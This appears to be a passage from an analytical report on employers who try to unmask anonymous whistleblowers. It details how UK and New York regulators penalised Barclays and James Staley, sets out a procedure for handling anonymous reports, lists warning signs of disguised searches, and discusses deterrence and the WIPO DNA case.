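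These rules apply to firms, but a single executive can ignore a firm's sound arrangements, so regulators also need rules for individuals. The FCA and the PRA fined Staley under a general duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, which does not mention whistleblowers. Such a duty can cover a search that no legislator foresaw, but it gives executives less warning than an explicit ban would.

Many employers have no regulator with comparable powers. England, for example, had no equivalent regulator for hospital managers, so nobody could have fined West Suffolk's executives under a similar rule.

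| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Is a search alone a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 11-3 | Forbids acts meant to identify a whistleblower | Yes, without justifiable grounds, but there is no penalty |
| US, SEC Rule 21F-17 | Forbids impeding communication with the SEC | Possibly; the HomeStreet order does not decide |
| US laws on fraud and telephone records | Forbid obtaining records by deception | Only if the method is illegal |
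| UK and EU data protection law | Limits the use of personal information | Only if the employer uses the information unlawfully |
| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Forbids detriment or dismissal for a protected disclosure | Only if the search is itself a detriment to someone who made one |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Requires states to ban retaliation and to penalise hindering reports or breaching confidentiality | Not expressly, though it may count as hindering or a breach of confidentiality |
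| UK financial rules, September 2016 | Require effective arrangements for anonymous reports | Not expressly, but it is evidence that the arrangements failed |

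## How the Barclays penalties were set

In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA each fined Staley about £321,200 over his search for the author of the first letter, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. That December the NYDFS fined the bank $15 million over the same events. The two UK regulators published their calculations, including the judgements that determined the size of their fines.

### The rule Staley broke

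Individual Conduct Rule 2 requires senior people at UK banks to act with due skill, care and diligence. The test is objective, so Staley could break the rule without meaning to. The FCA compared him with a reasonable chief executive in the same circumstances, and expected more of a chief executive than of other employees.

The case against Staley rested on a conflict of interest and a failure to consult. He was a subject of the letter and a key witness, so he should have realised that he might not be objective, kept his distance from the investigation and left Compliance in control of it. Instead, he directed part of the bank's response. The FCA treated his conversations with two friends outside the bank as further evidence that he was no longer impartial.

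The FCA thought that Staley, who was not an expert on whistleblowing, should have told Compliance that he intended to look for the author and obtained express confirmation that he could. It also criticised him for keeping no record of the call on 8 July or of his reasons for restarting the search.

The regulators did not have to prove that the author worked for Barclays, so the shareholder argument was no defence for Staley. A chief executive should stay out of an inquiry into his own conduct, no matter who requested the inquiry, and should consult experts when he is unsure which rules apply.

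When the FCA announced the fines, it said that he had made "serious errors of judgement" but had not committed the more serious breach of Rule 1, which requires integrity. This was the first case that either regulator had brought under the Senior Managers Regime, a set of rules introduced in 2016 to make senior bankers personally accountable.

### The FCA's five steps

The FCA uses a standard five-step method to fine individuals for most kinds of misconduct.

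| Step | What the FCA decided | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take away any gain | Staley made none | £0 |
| 2. Set a figure for seriousness | Level 2, or 10% of £4,589,048.62 | £458,904.86 |
| 3. Adjust for aggravating and mitigating factors | No change | £458,904.86 |
| 4. Increase the figure if it is too low to deter | No change | £458,904.86 |
| 5. Apply any discount for settling | 30% off | £321,233.40 |

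The FCA then rounded the result down to £321,200.

The £4,589,048.62 is Staley's "relevant income", meaning everything he received from the job before tax, including benefits. He had been chief executive for less than a year when the breach began, so the FCA scaled his earnings to a full year.

The FCA exercises most of its judgement in the second step, when it picks one of five levels of seriousness. Level 1 carries no fine, and each level above it adds 10% of relevant income, up to 40% at level 5. Staley's prominence as head of one of the world's largest banks pointed towards level 4 or 5. Three other factors pointed towards the lower levels: he made no profit, caused little or no loss or risk of loss to consumers and investors, and acted negligently rather than deliberately or recklessly.

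The FCA did not explain why these factors led to level 2 rather than level 3. Under its policy, all three milder factors are typical of levels 1, 2 and 3. The FCA referred to the impact of Staley's conduct on its objectives but didn't describe that impact in any detail. This is a large gap in the reasoning, because one level changed the penalty by £458,904.86 before the discount.

Two of the three milder factors also concern money, so they are a poor measure of the harm a search does. If Barclays employees had stopped reporting wrongdoing because of Staley, no customer would have lost money as a result, at least not for some time. A method based on profits and losses will tend to rate a search as less serious than, for example, selling people unsuitable investments.

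In the third step, the FCA counted against Staley the amount of material already published on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. This included a parliamentary commission's 2013 recommendations and the regulators' October 2015 policy statements. It counted his clean disciplinary record in his favour, and made no adjustment. It made none in the fourth step either, because it thought £458,904.86 was enough to deter him and others.

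The 30% discount was the standard reward for settling at the earliest stage. It saved Staley about £137,700 on the FCA's fine alone.

### A second fine for the same breach

The PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined Staley £321,230 under its own version of Rule 2. It normally starts from a person's income in the previous tax year, but Staley had worked at Barclays for only four months of that year, so it used the twelve months before the breach instead. This gave the same income as the FCA had used, and the PRA then applied the same 10% and discount. The £30 difference between the fines comes from rounding.

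The PRA has no fixed levels of seriousness, so it had to explain why it chose 10%, and its explanation is more informative than the FCA's. The PRA acknowledged that the search had cost Barclays nothing, but said it also judges senior people on risks that have not yet materialised. It had pointed out that the damage would have been high if Staley had succeeded. But it placed his behaviour "at the lower end of the scale" for breaches of Rule 2. The breach was brief and concerned a single incident, he had no disciplinary record, and nothing suggested he would do anything similar again.

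The PRA also gave him credit for stepping aside when his colleagues told him to. This was generous, because he restarted the search only twelve days later.

The two fines came to £642,430, or 14% of Staley's relevant income. Bloomberg put the total at about 10% of his annual income, but 10% was each regulator's rate before the discount. Without the discount, he would have paid £917,800, or 20%.

The PRA and the FCA both fined Staley for the same conduct. According to Mondaq's *PRA and FCA fine Barclays CEO James Staley over handling of whistleblowing*, a legal commentary, the two regulators had never before investigated one person for the same wrongdoing. In earlier cases, one had left the matter to the other, or each had pursued a separate breach. The PRA considered the FCA's fine, among other factors, but did not reduce its own penalty because it thought the amount was still proportionate.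 The FCA did not mention the PRA's fine in its calculation.

### What a higher level would have cost

The next table applies the FCA's other levels to the same income, with the same 30% discount. The last column assumes the PRA would again have matched the FCA's percentage. All figures are rounded to the nearest £1,000.

| Level | Share of income | FCA fine before discount | FCA fine after discount | Both fines after discount |
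|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 2 (actual) | 10% | £459,000 | £321,000 | £642,000 |
| 3 | 20% | £918,000 | £642,000 | £1,285,000 |
| 4 | 30% | £1,377,000 | £964,000 | £1,927,000 |
| 5 | 40% | £1,836,000 | £1,285,000 | £2,570,000 |

At level 3, the FCA's fine alone would have been almost exactly what Staley paid to both regulators combined. The second fine therefore cost him about as much as moving up one level would have. This is relevant to any claim that level 2 was too low, although neither regulator said it intended the fines to work this way.

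Even at level 5, the two fines together would have taken 56% of one year's income.

### The bonus and the job

In April 2018, after the regulators had issued draft warning notices, Barclays announced that its board had "unanimous confidence" in Staley and still recommended that shareholders re-elect him on 1 May. It would decide on his pay once the regulators had finished.

When the fines became public on 11 May, the bank said it would cut Staley's variable compensation for 2016 (pay that is not fixed in advance, such as a bonus) by £500,000, the Law Gazette reported. The cut was larger than either regulator's fine. Together, the cut and the fines cost Staley about £1.14 million, or a quarter of his relevant income.

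Barclays also pointed out that the regulators had not found Staley unfit to be chief executive. Staley said that his involvement had been inappropriate and that he accepted the sanctions. White and Jones (2018) reported in *Barclays CEO fined $1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower* (Reuters) that no regulator had previously fined the sitting chief executive of a major British bank. Staley stayed in the post until 31 October 2021.

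### Why New York fined the bank

The UK regulators fined only Staley. The NYDFS instead fined Barclays $15 million and, as American Banker's *Barclays penalty for whistleblower case; 1MDB case expands* reported, did not fine Staley. At the exchange rate of the time, the bank's penalty was about 18 times his two UK fines combined.

The main charge was that Barclays had breached New York's Banking Law by conducting its business in an "unsafe and unsound" manner, because it lacked effective governance and controls for its whistleblowing programme. Published accounts differ on the second charge. According to *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the bank had failed to report misconduct to the department immediately after discovering it. Hamblin links the charge to the false description that the bank's analyst gave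 the postal inspector. Both accounts could be right if that description was part of the misconduct the bank should have reported.

Hamblin also writes that the department persuaded a federal court to find against the bank. This appears to be a mistake, since Barclays (2018) told the London Stock Exchange that it had settled with the department.

The search that the state regulator punished was ordered from London, but Barclays had a New York branch with 215 staff, Staley kept a second office there, and the second letter had arrived in the city. KYC360 reports that the bank had also twice assured the department that its whistleblowing systems were sound. Hamblin traces these assurances to 2015, after the department had taken action against Barclays over currency trading, and thinks they were the department's main grounds for stepping in. That would help explain why the regulator fined the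 bank, which had given the assurances before Staley joined.

The department blamed other executives and the directors as well as Staley. According to Cooley and Robinson, it found that the bank's policies were generally suitable, apart from the gap for complaints about senior managers, but that senior people did not follow them. The department also credited the bank with "very substantial" cooperation, but the available summaries of the order do not show how it arrived at $15 million or how much the cooperation reduced the penalty.

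Its superintendent, Maria Vullo, praised Staley's "commendable and constructive steps to accept responsibility", Beyoud reports. In the same announcement, she said that actions at the top of the bank had created an atmosphere in which employees might doubt it was safe to raise concerns.

### Why the UK regulators fined the man

The FCA and the PRA did not say why they chose not to fine Barclays, but it was probably because they would have struggled to show that the bank had broken their rules. Their detailed whistleblowing rules took full effect only about a month after the search ended. Until then, the FCA had only encouraged firms to adopt suitable procedures. The PRA already required banks to give employees an independent channel for reporting breaches, but Barclays had one, and the team that ran it had told the security staff to stop the search.

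Rule 2 was already in force and applied to Staley personally. Under its penalty policy, the FCA also considers whether to act against the firm, the individual or both, and treats misconduct as more serious the more senior the person is. The facts the regulators published were mostly about Staley, who had ignored advice, so a case against him was the natural choice.

The regulators said they had "some concerns" about Barclays' whistleblowing systems. To address these, they required the bank to report to them every year until the end of 2020.

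The UK regulators did not fine the bank, although its security department had carried out the search and Staley's chief of staff had known about it. New York fined only the bank, so in effect the shareholders paid, though they had done nothing wrong. When Barclays announced in December 2018 that all the regulatory investigations were over, Staley was the only person a regulator was known to have fined.

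### Was the outcome too mild?

According to Mondaq, some commentators asked why the regulators had not banned Staley. Mondaq answered that the facts pointed to negligence, not deliberate wrongdoing. It also noted that level 2 is the lowest level at which the FCA normally imposes a fine, which could be used to argue for or against a ban.

The critics' best argument is that "negligent" is too mild a word for Staley's conduct. The FCA accepted that he knew from the meeting on 29 June that tracing anonymous letters was sensitive and carried risks for the bank, yet he restarted the search days after a second warning on 8 July. Someone who knowingly takes a risk is usually called reckless, and the FCA treats recklessness as typical of levels 4 and 5.

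According to the UK regulators, he had misunderstood the second warning. If so, he was negligent in failing to check, as a careful person would have, but he did not knowingly break the bank's rules. The NYDFS, New York's regulator, published an account of the call that casts doubt on this explanation, but the UK cases had closed seven months earlier.

The settlement also meant that no tribunal examined whether Staley had acted with integrity. Staley got a discount on his fine and avoided a finding about his integrity, and the regulators got a quick result in their first case under the new regime. Nobody outside the negotiations can rule out that the regulators accepted a weaker finding in order to settle, though these benefits don't show that they did.

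The FCA and the PRA defended the penalty as proportionate to Staley's seniority and to the potential impact of the breach. They also counted the publication of their notices as a public censure, in addition to the fines.

The decision not to ban Staley is easier to defend than the choice of level 2. To ban someone, the FCA must conclude that the person is not "fit and proper", which it judges mainly by honesty, integrity and reputation, by competence, and by financial soundness. The regulators had accepted that Staley was honest, so they would have had to call him incompetent because of one episode in an otherwise clean record. Level 3 would have needed no new findings, because the FCA could have given more weight to his position and the two warnings and still have called him negligent.

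### The 2025 ban

The FCA eventually banned Staley from senior roles in finance, but over a different matter. In August 2019 it asked Barclays about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Staley approved the bank's reply, which said that he and Epstein had not been close and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays. In fact, Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" friends, and they had exchanged emails until days before Barclays announced his appointment. The FCA made no finding that Staley knew of Epstein's alleged crimes.

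The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2023) proposed a fine of £1,812,800 as well as the ban. It used the same five steps as in 2018 and most of the same factors. Staley was again a prominent chief executive who had made no profit and caused little or no loss to consumers. But this time the FCA found that he had been reckless and had lacked integrity, and it chose level 4, which raised the rate from 10% of his income to 30%. At 30%, the FCA's 2018 fine for the search would have been about £1.38 million before any discount, three times the figure it used.

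The FCA raised the new penalty by 10%, from £1,648,057 to £1,812,862 before rounding, because of the 2018 finding against him. The increase of £164,805 is about half of what the FCA had fined him for the search itself. The FCA also cited the earlier case to support the ban. It acknowledged that the two matters were unconnected, but thought that someone who had been in trouble only a year before should have taken particular care over what he told his regulator.

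Staley challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the FCA. In June 2025 the Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92. The FCA (2025) attributes the reduction to Barclays' decision, after the FCA published its case, to withhold deferred shares that Staley might otherwise have received. The 10% increase may therefore still be part of the fine, but the FCA's final notice gives only the total and does not show whether the search at Barclays increased it.

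## What to do when an anonymous report arrives

In addition to the fines on Staley and Barclays, regulators in London and New York required the bank to change how it handled whistleblowers' reports, to make another search for a whistleblower less likely. Outram gave hospitals similar advice after the West Suffolk case, and Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency published revised guidelines for employers on 31 March 2026. Together these documents set out most of a procedure for an employer that receives an anonymous letter.

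These rules and recommendations differ in legal force. The UK requirements applied only to Barclays and covered cases up to the end of 2020. Outram could only advise. In January 2019 the NYDFS issued guidance to every institution it regulates, but LexBlog's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Guidance on Whistleblowing Programs* describes it as non-binding. Japan's guidelines are compulsory for employers with more than 300 workers, and smaller ones must try to follow them. Any other employer can adopt the steps voluntarily, and most cost little.

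### 1. Treat it as a whistleblower's report

Whoever opens an anonymous letter should assume that a whistleblower wrote it until solid evidence shows otherwise. MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR* recounts that Staley did the opposite, placing a letter outside the bank's policy because of its author's status. UK banks can no longer argue this because, as the FCA points out, firms have had to protect people who raise concerns since 7 September 2016, whether or not they are workers. The NYDFS definition is similarly broad, covering mismanagement and unfair conduct as well as crime.

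A report may also arrive by an unusual route or never mention whistleblowing. According to Orrick, the changes Barclays made for the NYDFS included a procedure recognising that a concern can be whistleblowing even if it arrives outside the official channels. West Suffolk needed the same rule. When Dr C emailed the chair about the anaesthetist's self-injection, the trust did not treat it as a formal concern, partly because she had not used the official term "speaking up". Outram advises hospitals to follow their policy whether or not the person cites it.

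If the assumption is wrong, the employer has logged a letter that it could have thrown away. The opposite mistake is much worse, because an employer that finds out who wrote the letter cannot undo that knowledge.

### 2. Keep it from the people it accuses

Barclays also had to set up procedures to avoid passing a report to the person it is about. This is hardest to avoid when the letter goes to several directors, as the first Barclays letter did. Each recipient should send the original to the whistleblowing team and forward it to nobody else.

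West Suffolk's chair broke this rule with a signed email in which Dr C complained about the human resources department and the medical director. She had marked it "In Confidence", but the chair passed it to the chief executive without asking her. This led to the meeting where the chief executive and the director of workforce confronted her about her conduct.

Japan's guidelines require employers to keep anyone involved in a case from handling it. In its commentary, the Consumer Affairs Agency (消費者庁) gives typical examples: people who stand to lose from the findings, and relatives of the whistleblower or the accused. If the employer discovers the connection later, it must remove the person then. The agency allows someone with a connection to take part if an impartial department monitors the work closely enough to keep it fair. An employer should be reluctant to use this exception for an anonymous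 report, since monitoring cannot stop a reader from guessing who wrote it.

The accused will eventually have to answer the allegation, but they do not need to see the letter. An investigator can paraphrase the allegation for them, leaving out the postmark and incidental details that might identify the author. If the accused might still guess who wrote it, the agency advises warning them not to retaliate.

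It also recommends locking up the documents, letting as few people as possible read them, logging who opens the electronic files, and replacing names with pseudonyms. It suggests checking that the email system does not automatically copy messages to the hotline to the sender's manager.

### 3. Give it to someone independent of management

When a report concerns senior executives, Japan's guidelines require the employer to handle it independently of them. The people handling it can work under the supervision of outside directors or auditors, or report to them as well as to management. An outside hotline helps, but the agency stresses that the investigation and any correction must also be independent.

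The revision that took effect on 1 December 2026 extended these rules on independence and conflicts of interest to reports that bypass the hotline, including reports to the authorities or the press, if the employer needs to investigate. Atsumi & Sakai (2026), a Japanese law firm, expected the wider rules to have a large effect on corporate investigations. The Hyogo author first sent his document to outsiders, more than two years before this change. Under the new rules, a prefecture that received such a document could not let the accused run the inquiry on the grounds that it had first gone to outsiders.

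The NYDFS guidance suggests that allegations against senior managers may need to go immediately to the general counsel or to outside lawyers. For a complaint about the chief executive, outside lawyers chosen by the non-executive directors are safer, because a general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. These lawyers should not be the company's regular advisers. The Consumer Affairs Agency warns that some people hesitate to report to a company's usual law firm, and advises against hiring any firm whose neutrality is open to doubt.

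Outram points to guidance from May 2018 that already required English hospital trusts to tell their Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, the member of staff responsible for helping people raise concerns, about complaints against directors. Trusts also had to tell the national NHS body and the Care Quality Commission. West Suffolk had a trained guardian, but nobody consulted him.

### 4. Investigate the allegation, and ask why nobody signed it

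An employer in Japan must investigate a report to its hotline unless it has a justified reason not to. According to the agency, an employer has such a reason if, for example, it has already resolved the matter, or if it cannot reach the whistleblower and would struggle to establish the facts. The agency adds that employers should judge objectively whether a matter is resolved, since the whistleblower may disagree, and should check whether the problem has returned.

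That advice fits West Suffolk, where the executives believed they had dealt properly with the self-injection and so saw nothing left to investigate. Asking Outram's first question, why somebody had written the letter, would have tested that belief. The trust could have started with its own emails. In March 2018 the clinical director of anaesthetics had emailed two executives on successive days about a possible risk to patients, and neither had replied. A manager who found those emails would have learned more about why someone might write anonymously than they could from a handwriting expert.

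If the files don't contain the answer, the employer can ask all staff. The agency suggests regular anonymous surveys about compliance, which can show whether people trust the hotline without singling anyone out.

Outram also insists on keeping concerns separate from discipline. If a manager complains about the conduct of someone who might have written the letter, a different person should handle the complaint through the normal process, without mentioning the letter. A complaint that nobody thought worth raising before the letter arrived deserves particular suspicion.

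### 5. Tell security staff to refuse an executive's word

Security, IT and human resources staff should take no step to identify an author unless the whistleblowing team has sent them written approval for it directly, rather than through the person who wants the search. None of the published remedies states the rule in exactly these words. It builds on the instruction, reported by Hamblin, to wait for Compliance's express approval. That instruction failed because Barclays' security chief took Staley's word that he had clearance.

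A written rule also makes it easier for staff to refuse an improper order. A junior analyst who doesn't dare tell a chief executive that an order is improper can still reply that Compliance has to send the form first.

Barclays changed the oversight of its security office after the search. It had also hired the law firm Clifford Chance to review how that office ran investigations and dealt with law enforcement, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Imposition of New Requirements Pursuant to Section 55M(5)* (2018). The firm recommended changes to the office's policies, training, case management and contacts with outsiders. The consultancy Deloitte, in a second review, found the bank's whistleblowing policies already detailed but suggested improvements. Staley had ordered a search despite those policies, so the rules for the security office probably mattered more than improvements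 to the whistleblowing policies.

Employers in Japan must act against staff who search for a whistleblower without justifiable grounds, and must tell employees about their measures to prevent such searches (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A security officer who knows this has a personal reason to ask for the approval.

### 6. Record every request to identify the author

For each year from 2018 to 2020, Barclays had to tell the PRA how many times it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. For each attempt, it had to explain how it had followed its policy and hand over the whistleblowing team's records. It also had to report every claim of retaliation, and every case involving an allegation against a senior manager or director, naming the person and describing who had overseen the investigation. Each report was due by 31 March of the following year.

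The NYDFS settlement similarly required a written plan for improving the whistleblowing programme and a report on all complaints since January 2017, including any retaliation and any attempts to identify the complainants.

The two regulators required the bank to account for each search but did not ban searches outright. The requirement should discourage any search that nobody could justify in writing. But a report based on the whistleblowing team's records will omit any search the team does not know about, and Staley restarted his search without consulting Compliance.

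An employer can reduce this risk by recording every request to identify a whistleblower, including refused ones, as well as every search. Security and IT should keep their own record of who asked, when, why and what answer they got, and someone independent should compare it with the whistleblowing team's log. If Barclays had logged the request that colleagues blocked in June 2016, anyone who checked the log in July would have seen that Staley was trying again.

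Outram found large gaps in West Suffolk's records of decisions that could have ended someone's career. She remarked that the NHS routinely tells clinicians that if something is not written down, it did not happen. She said the same rule applies to managers.

### 7. Tell the board

Until 2021, Barclays' whistleblowers' champion had to certify each year that the bank's report was accurate and complete, that its senior managers and directors had done their whistleblowing training, and that its systems met the PRA's rules. If the systems fell short, the bank had to list the faults and say how it would correct them. The Bank of England called these measures the first of their kind for a regulated firm.

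A champion who has to vouch for the figures with a signature has a strong reason to question the security office first. But the PRA left a weakness by letting an executive director sign if the champion was absent, because that director might work for the subject of a report.

West Suffolk's board did not discuss the fingerprinting even after the press reported it, because by then it was part of a confidential disciplinary case. Outram thought an earlier discussion might have made the executives reconsider.

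A board can supervise the handling of an anonymous report without reading it. Its independent members need to know that the report has arrived, broadly what is alleged, who is handling it and whether anyone has asked for the author's name. Directors accused in the report should leave the room when the board discusses it. If most of the board is accused, the person handling the report should go to the regulator.

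### When may an employer look for the author?

Outram thinks it is virtually impossible for an NHS organisation to reliably identify who wrote an anonymous letter. That is a good reason for a general rule against trying, but the rule may need exceptions for letters that do more than report wrongdoing, such as death threats.

The answers in the table are inferences from what went wrong at Barclays, West Suffolk and Hyogo, because no regulator in these cases has ruled on the four situations it covers. They start from the principle that the reason for a search must be a serious wrong that would matter just as much if the letter had contained no allegation against the employer. In Japan, an employer should take legal advice before relying on any of these answers, because the only official example of justifiable grounds for a search is a question that the person handling the report needs to ask.

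| Situation | Who should decide | Evidence needed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | Anyone can call the police, who decide whether to trace the author | Words that threaten physical harm | The employer protects the people at risk and preserves the letter, but does no tracing itself |
| Extortion | An independent director, with outside lawyers, decides whether to go to the police | A demand for money or a favour in return for silence | The police investigate the demand; someone else investigates the allegation |
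| Theft of patient data | The data protection officer, or an outsider if that person has a conflict of interest | Signs that someone took the data from records without a proper reason | The same steps as for any similar breach, ending when those steps do |
| False and malicious report | Non-executive directors whom the report does not accuse, after the investigation ends | Proof that the main claim is false and that the author knew it | One lawful method, approved in writing, with an end date |

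A threat of violence is the easiest case, because the police can act faster than an employer and have powers it lacks. But an employer may stretch the word "threat", as Barclays' analyst did to get the postal inspector's help. Whoever calls the police should read them the exact words and tell them about any allegation in the letter. The employer should also ask the police to give the author's name only to people who need it to stay safe. If the author is an employee, the employer can discipline them for the threat, but it must still investigate what they reported.

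Extortion is easy to confuse with ordinary whistleblowing. A letter is extortion if its author offers to keep quiet in return for a payment or favour. An author who writes "Fix this or I will go to the regulator" is asking the employer to obey the law. Wanting money doesn't make someone an extortionist either, because several US agencies pay whistleblowers large rewards.

Stolen patient data is the hardest of the four because a hospital cannot ignore a possible breach. Outram, however, called that duty "only one aspect" of the West Suffolk case. The data protection officer should first check whether the information could only have come from the records. If it could have come from a label or a conversation, there may be no breach to investigate.

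If the access log shows that a nurse opened the patient's record for no obvious reason, the officer can ask her why, as with any other patient's record, but should not ask whether she wrote the letter. If she volunteers that she did, the officer has to keep that secret, and someone outside the hospital's management should advise on whether the law protects what she did before anyone considers disciplining her. The theft of thousands of records for sale is different, because the hospital would have to find the thief even if no letter had arrived.

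Barclays' policy allowed a search for the author of a false and malicious report. That seems the strongest case for a search, but malice is very hard to prove because the employer has to show what the author knew, and it usually cannot do that without knowing who the author is. It would need proof in the letter itself, such as a forged invoice, and even then the author might have received the forgery from someone else and believed it. Outram says the threshold for disciplining someone over a malicious concern is high, and that hospitals should be "extremely slow" to question motives.

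Knowing who wrote a false report would also add little, since the employer can clear the accused by publishing its finding that the accusation is false. If the writer forged documents or committed another crime, the police can look for that person. A private search makes sense only if the false reports continue and are doing serious harm, and the police will not act.

### Signs that a search has begun under another name

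Few people who order a search call it one. West Suffolk's ran as an inquiry into a data breach, Barclays' as a security matter, and Hyogo's became a misconduct case. All of these can be genuine, so the label reveals little. The following signs are more useful:

- Nobody is investigating the allegation, or that inquiry has closed, while the other one continues.
- The person who ordered the inquiry, or who receives its results, appears in the report.
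- Investigators have the original letter or envelope. Someone tracing lost data needs to know which data went missing, and rarely needs the handwriting.
- The description has grown more alarming. A complaint has become a "threat", a "campaign" or a "leak", with no new facts to explain the change.
- The suspects are mostly people who complained about the same subject before.
- Investigators search emails for phrases from the letter, or ask for fingerprints, writing samples or private phones.
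- Managers ask staff whether they have spoken to a regulator, as HomeStreet's did, or treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt.
- The inquiry carries on after its official question has been answered or has run out of leads.
- The only proof of approval is that somebody says they have it.

The first two are the most serious. Some of the others can have innocent explanations. For example, an investigator might need the original letter to test whether an enclosed document is genuine. A director who sees several of them together should stop the inquiry until someone independent has reviewed it. The material may identify the author, but it is also evidence of what the employer did, so the director should have it sealed rather than destroyed.

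An employee who receives a suspicious request can ask the whistleblowing team in writing whether it approved the request, keep a copy, and wait for a reply before acting on the request. If the team is involved or does not answer, the employee can go to the whistleblowers' champion or another independent director, and then to the regulator. At West Suffolk, according to Outram, the only safeguard that worked was outside the hospital, when two members of staff took the matter to the national NHS body and the Care Quality Commission.

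## Whether the consequences deter further searches

Records and written approvals make a search harder to carry out, while a penalty is meant to deter an executive from attempting one. Whether it does depends on its size, the chance that the search is discovered, who pays, and what the executive hopes to gain.

### What a search costs the person who orders it

A simple measure of a penalty is its expected cost, the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Staley's two fines came to £642,430. If an executive in his position had a one-in-four chance of being discovered and receiving the same fines, the expected cost would be about £160,600, or 3.5% of Staley's income that year. The one-in-four chance is only illustrative, because nobody knows how many searches stay hidden.

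| Chance of discovery and punishment | Expected cost of the fines | Expected cost including the £500,000 bonus cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £64,200 (1.4% of income) | £114,200 (2.5%) |
| 25% | £160,600 (3.5%) | £285,600 (6.2%) |
| 50% | £321,200 (7.0%) | £571,200 (12.4%) |
| 100% | £642,400 (14.0%) | £1,142,400 (24.9%) |

An expected cost of 3.5% of income equals a 3.5% chance of losing a year's pay. A letter accusing a chief executive of misconduct can easily seem more dangerous than that. If the executive thinks finding the author would cut the risk of losing the job by five percentage points, the search looks worthwhile, even before counting later years' pay or a wish to protect a friend.

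Regulators can make up for a low chance of discovery with larger fines, but only to a point. If one search in four is discovered, the fines would have to total about £2.57 million, four times what Staley paid, for the expected cost to equal what he paid. That is roughly what the two regulators would have charged at level 5, the top of the FCA's scale, after the settlement discount. If fewer than one search in four is discovered, even level 5 fines are too low. The FCA can increase a fine further for deterrence, but in 2018 it saw no need to.

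This calculation leaves out bad publicity and career damage, which may matter more to a wealthy executive than the fine. It also assumes that the executive knows a search is wrong. The UK regulators accepted that Staley thought the decision was his to make, and Hyogo's deputy governor testified that he did not know the law might protect the author. A fine cannot deter people who think they are doing nothing wrong, though news of another person's fine might prompt them to check whether a search is allowed.

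Staley had to pay his own fines because FCA rules forbid firms from paying an employee's penalty. Shareholders bore the $15 million that New York fined Barclays and the $500,000 penalty that HomeStreet paid. Company penalties like these give directors a reason to tighten controls, but they cost the person who wants to identify a whistleblower very little.

### How the searches came to light

| Search | Who revealed it | How long after it began |
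|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Another whistleblower told the board | About seven months |
| West Suffolk Hospital | Staff told national NHS bodies, and doctors told a professional association | About six months; almost a year before the press reported it |
| Hyogo Prefecture | The governor announced that he had removed the author; officials later described the search under oath | Six days for the announcement, more than five months for the testimony |
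| HomeStreet | The SEC, which was already investigating the bank's accounts | 21 months before the SEC made it public |

The press learned of the search at West Suffolk because doctors approached the Doctors' Association UK, which represents NHS doctors. According to the association's *a finger-printing 'witch hunt' at West Suffolk to identify a whistleblower* (2020), it took the story to The Guardian, which published it on 11 December 2019.

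No audit or routine check by a board uncovered any of the four searches. The searches at Barclays and West Suffolk came to light only because an employee decided to speak. HomeStreet questioned people who were about to deal with the SEC anyway. Hyogo's governor did not hide that he had found the author, probably because he saw nothing wrong with it.

The Barclays case suggests that a search can easily stay hidden, since the board took months to find out even though several people knew. West Suffolk's managers were much less likely to keep theirs secret, because they emailed 131 people and asked seven for fingerprints. If an executive asks one technician to check an email log, only two people know, and neither has much reason to talk.

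The known cases are a biased sample that probably includes too many clumsy and failed searches. An employer that quietly identifies a whistleblower can wait a few months and dismiss them, citing some other reason, and the whistleblower may never learn that anyone was looking. The failures at Barclays and West Suffolk therefore do not show that searches usually fail.

The sample also makes punishment look more likely than it is. Only one of these four exposed searches led a regulator to fine the person who ordered it. Hyogo's governor lost office, but voters returned him two months later. If one search in four comes to light, and one in four of those ends in a personal fine, the chance of a fine is one in sixteen. The expected cost of Staley's fines would then be about £40,000, or 0.9% of his income. Four cases are far too few to establish a rate, but they show why the chance of discovery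 overstates the searcher's risk of punishment.

### The DNA samples at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency in Geneva that deals with patents and copyright. In late 2007, somebody took personal items from three of its staff without their consent and gave the items to the Swiss police for DNA testing, apparently to find out who had written anonymous letters about Francis Gurry, then a candidate to lead the agency. The 2007 date comes from a summary of the UN's investigation; some press reports give 2008, the year Gurry took office.

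*Member States Seek Details Of UN Investigation On Alleged Misconduct At WIPO* (New, 2016) brought the summary to the press. It reports that the tests were inconclusive and that a hospital had accidentally made a copy of the results public. Miranda Brown, a former adviser to Gurry, complained to a UN labour tribunal in February 2014. Two months later James Pooley, the most senior American at WIPO, made wider accusations, including that Gurry had steered a contract to an acquaintance. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which investigates misconduct, received the case only in April 2015, more than seven years after the events.

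The OIOS report of March 2016 did not establish who had taken the samples. According to the summary, OIOS found "strong indications" that Gurry had a direct interest in the test results, but no evidence that he had been involved in taking the samples or had tried to suppress an investigation. OIOS also found that he had directly influenced the contract process, and that his conduct might fall short of the standards for WIPO staff.

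Fox News' *Autocratic UN agency head broke rules with sensitive cybersecurity contract award* draws on a heavily redacted copy of the full report. Swiss police and justice officials, who probably knew who had delivered the items, refused to cooperate with OIOS. One sample also carried the DNA of a UN security employee, who denied taking the sample. Gurry denied any part in the matter and said he had no authority over the security service.

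The finding of "no evidence" therefore only weakly clears Gurry, since the most likely witnesses did not talk, but it is not evidence against him either. Fox News' *Frustration growing as UN agency keeps scandal report under wraps* points out that the complaint accused him of probably directing others to take the samples, not of taking them himself. Being "involved" could include giving an order, but the summary does not address that accusation separately. This may not have been an employer's search, because nobody has established that the person who took the items was acting for WIPO. The letters may not have been whistleblowing either, since New describes them as threatening.

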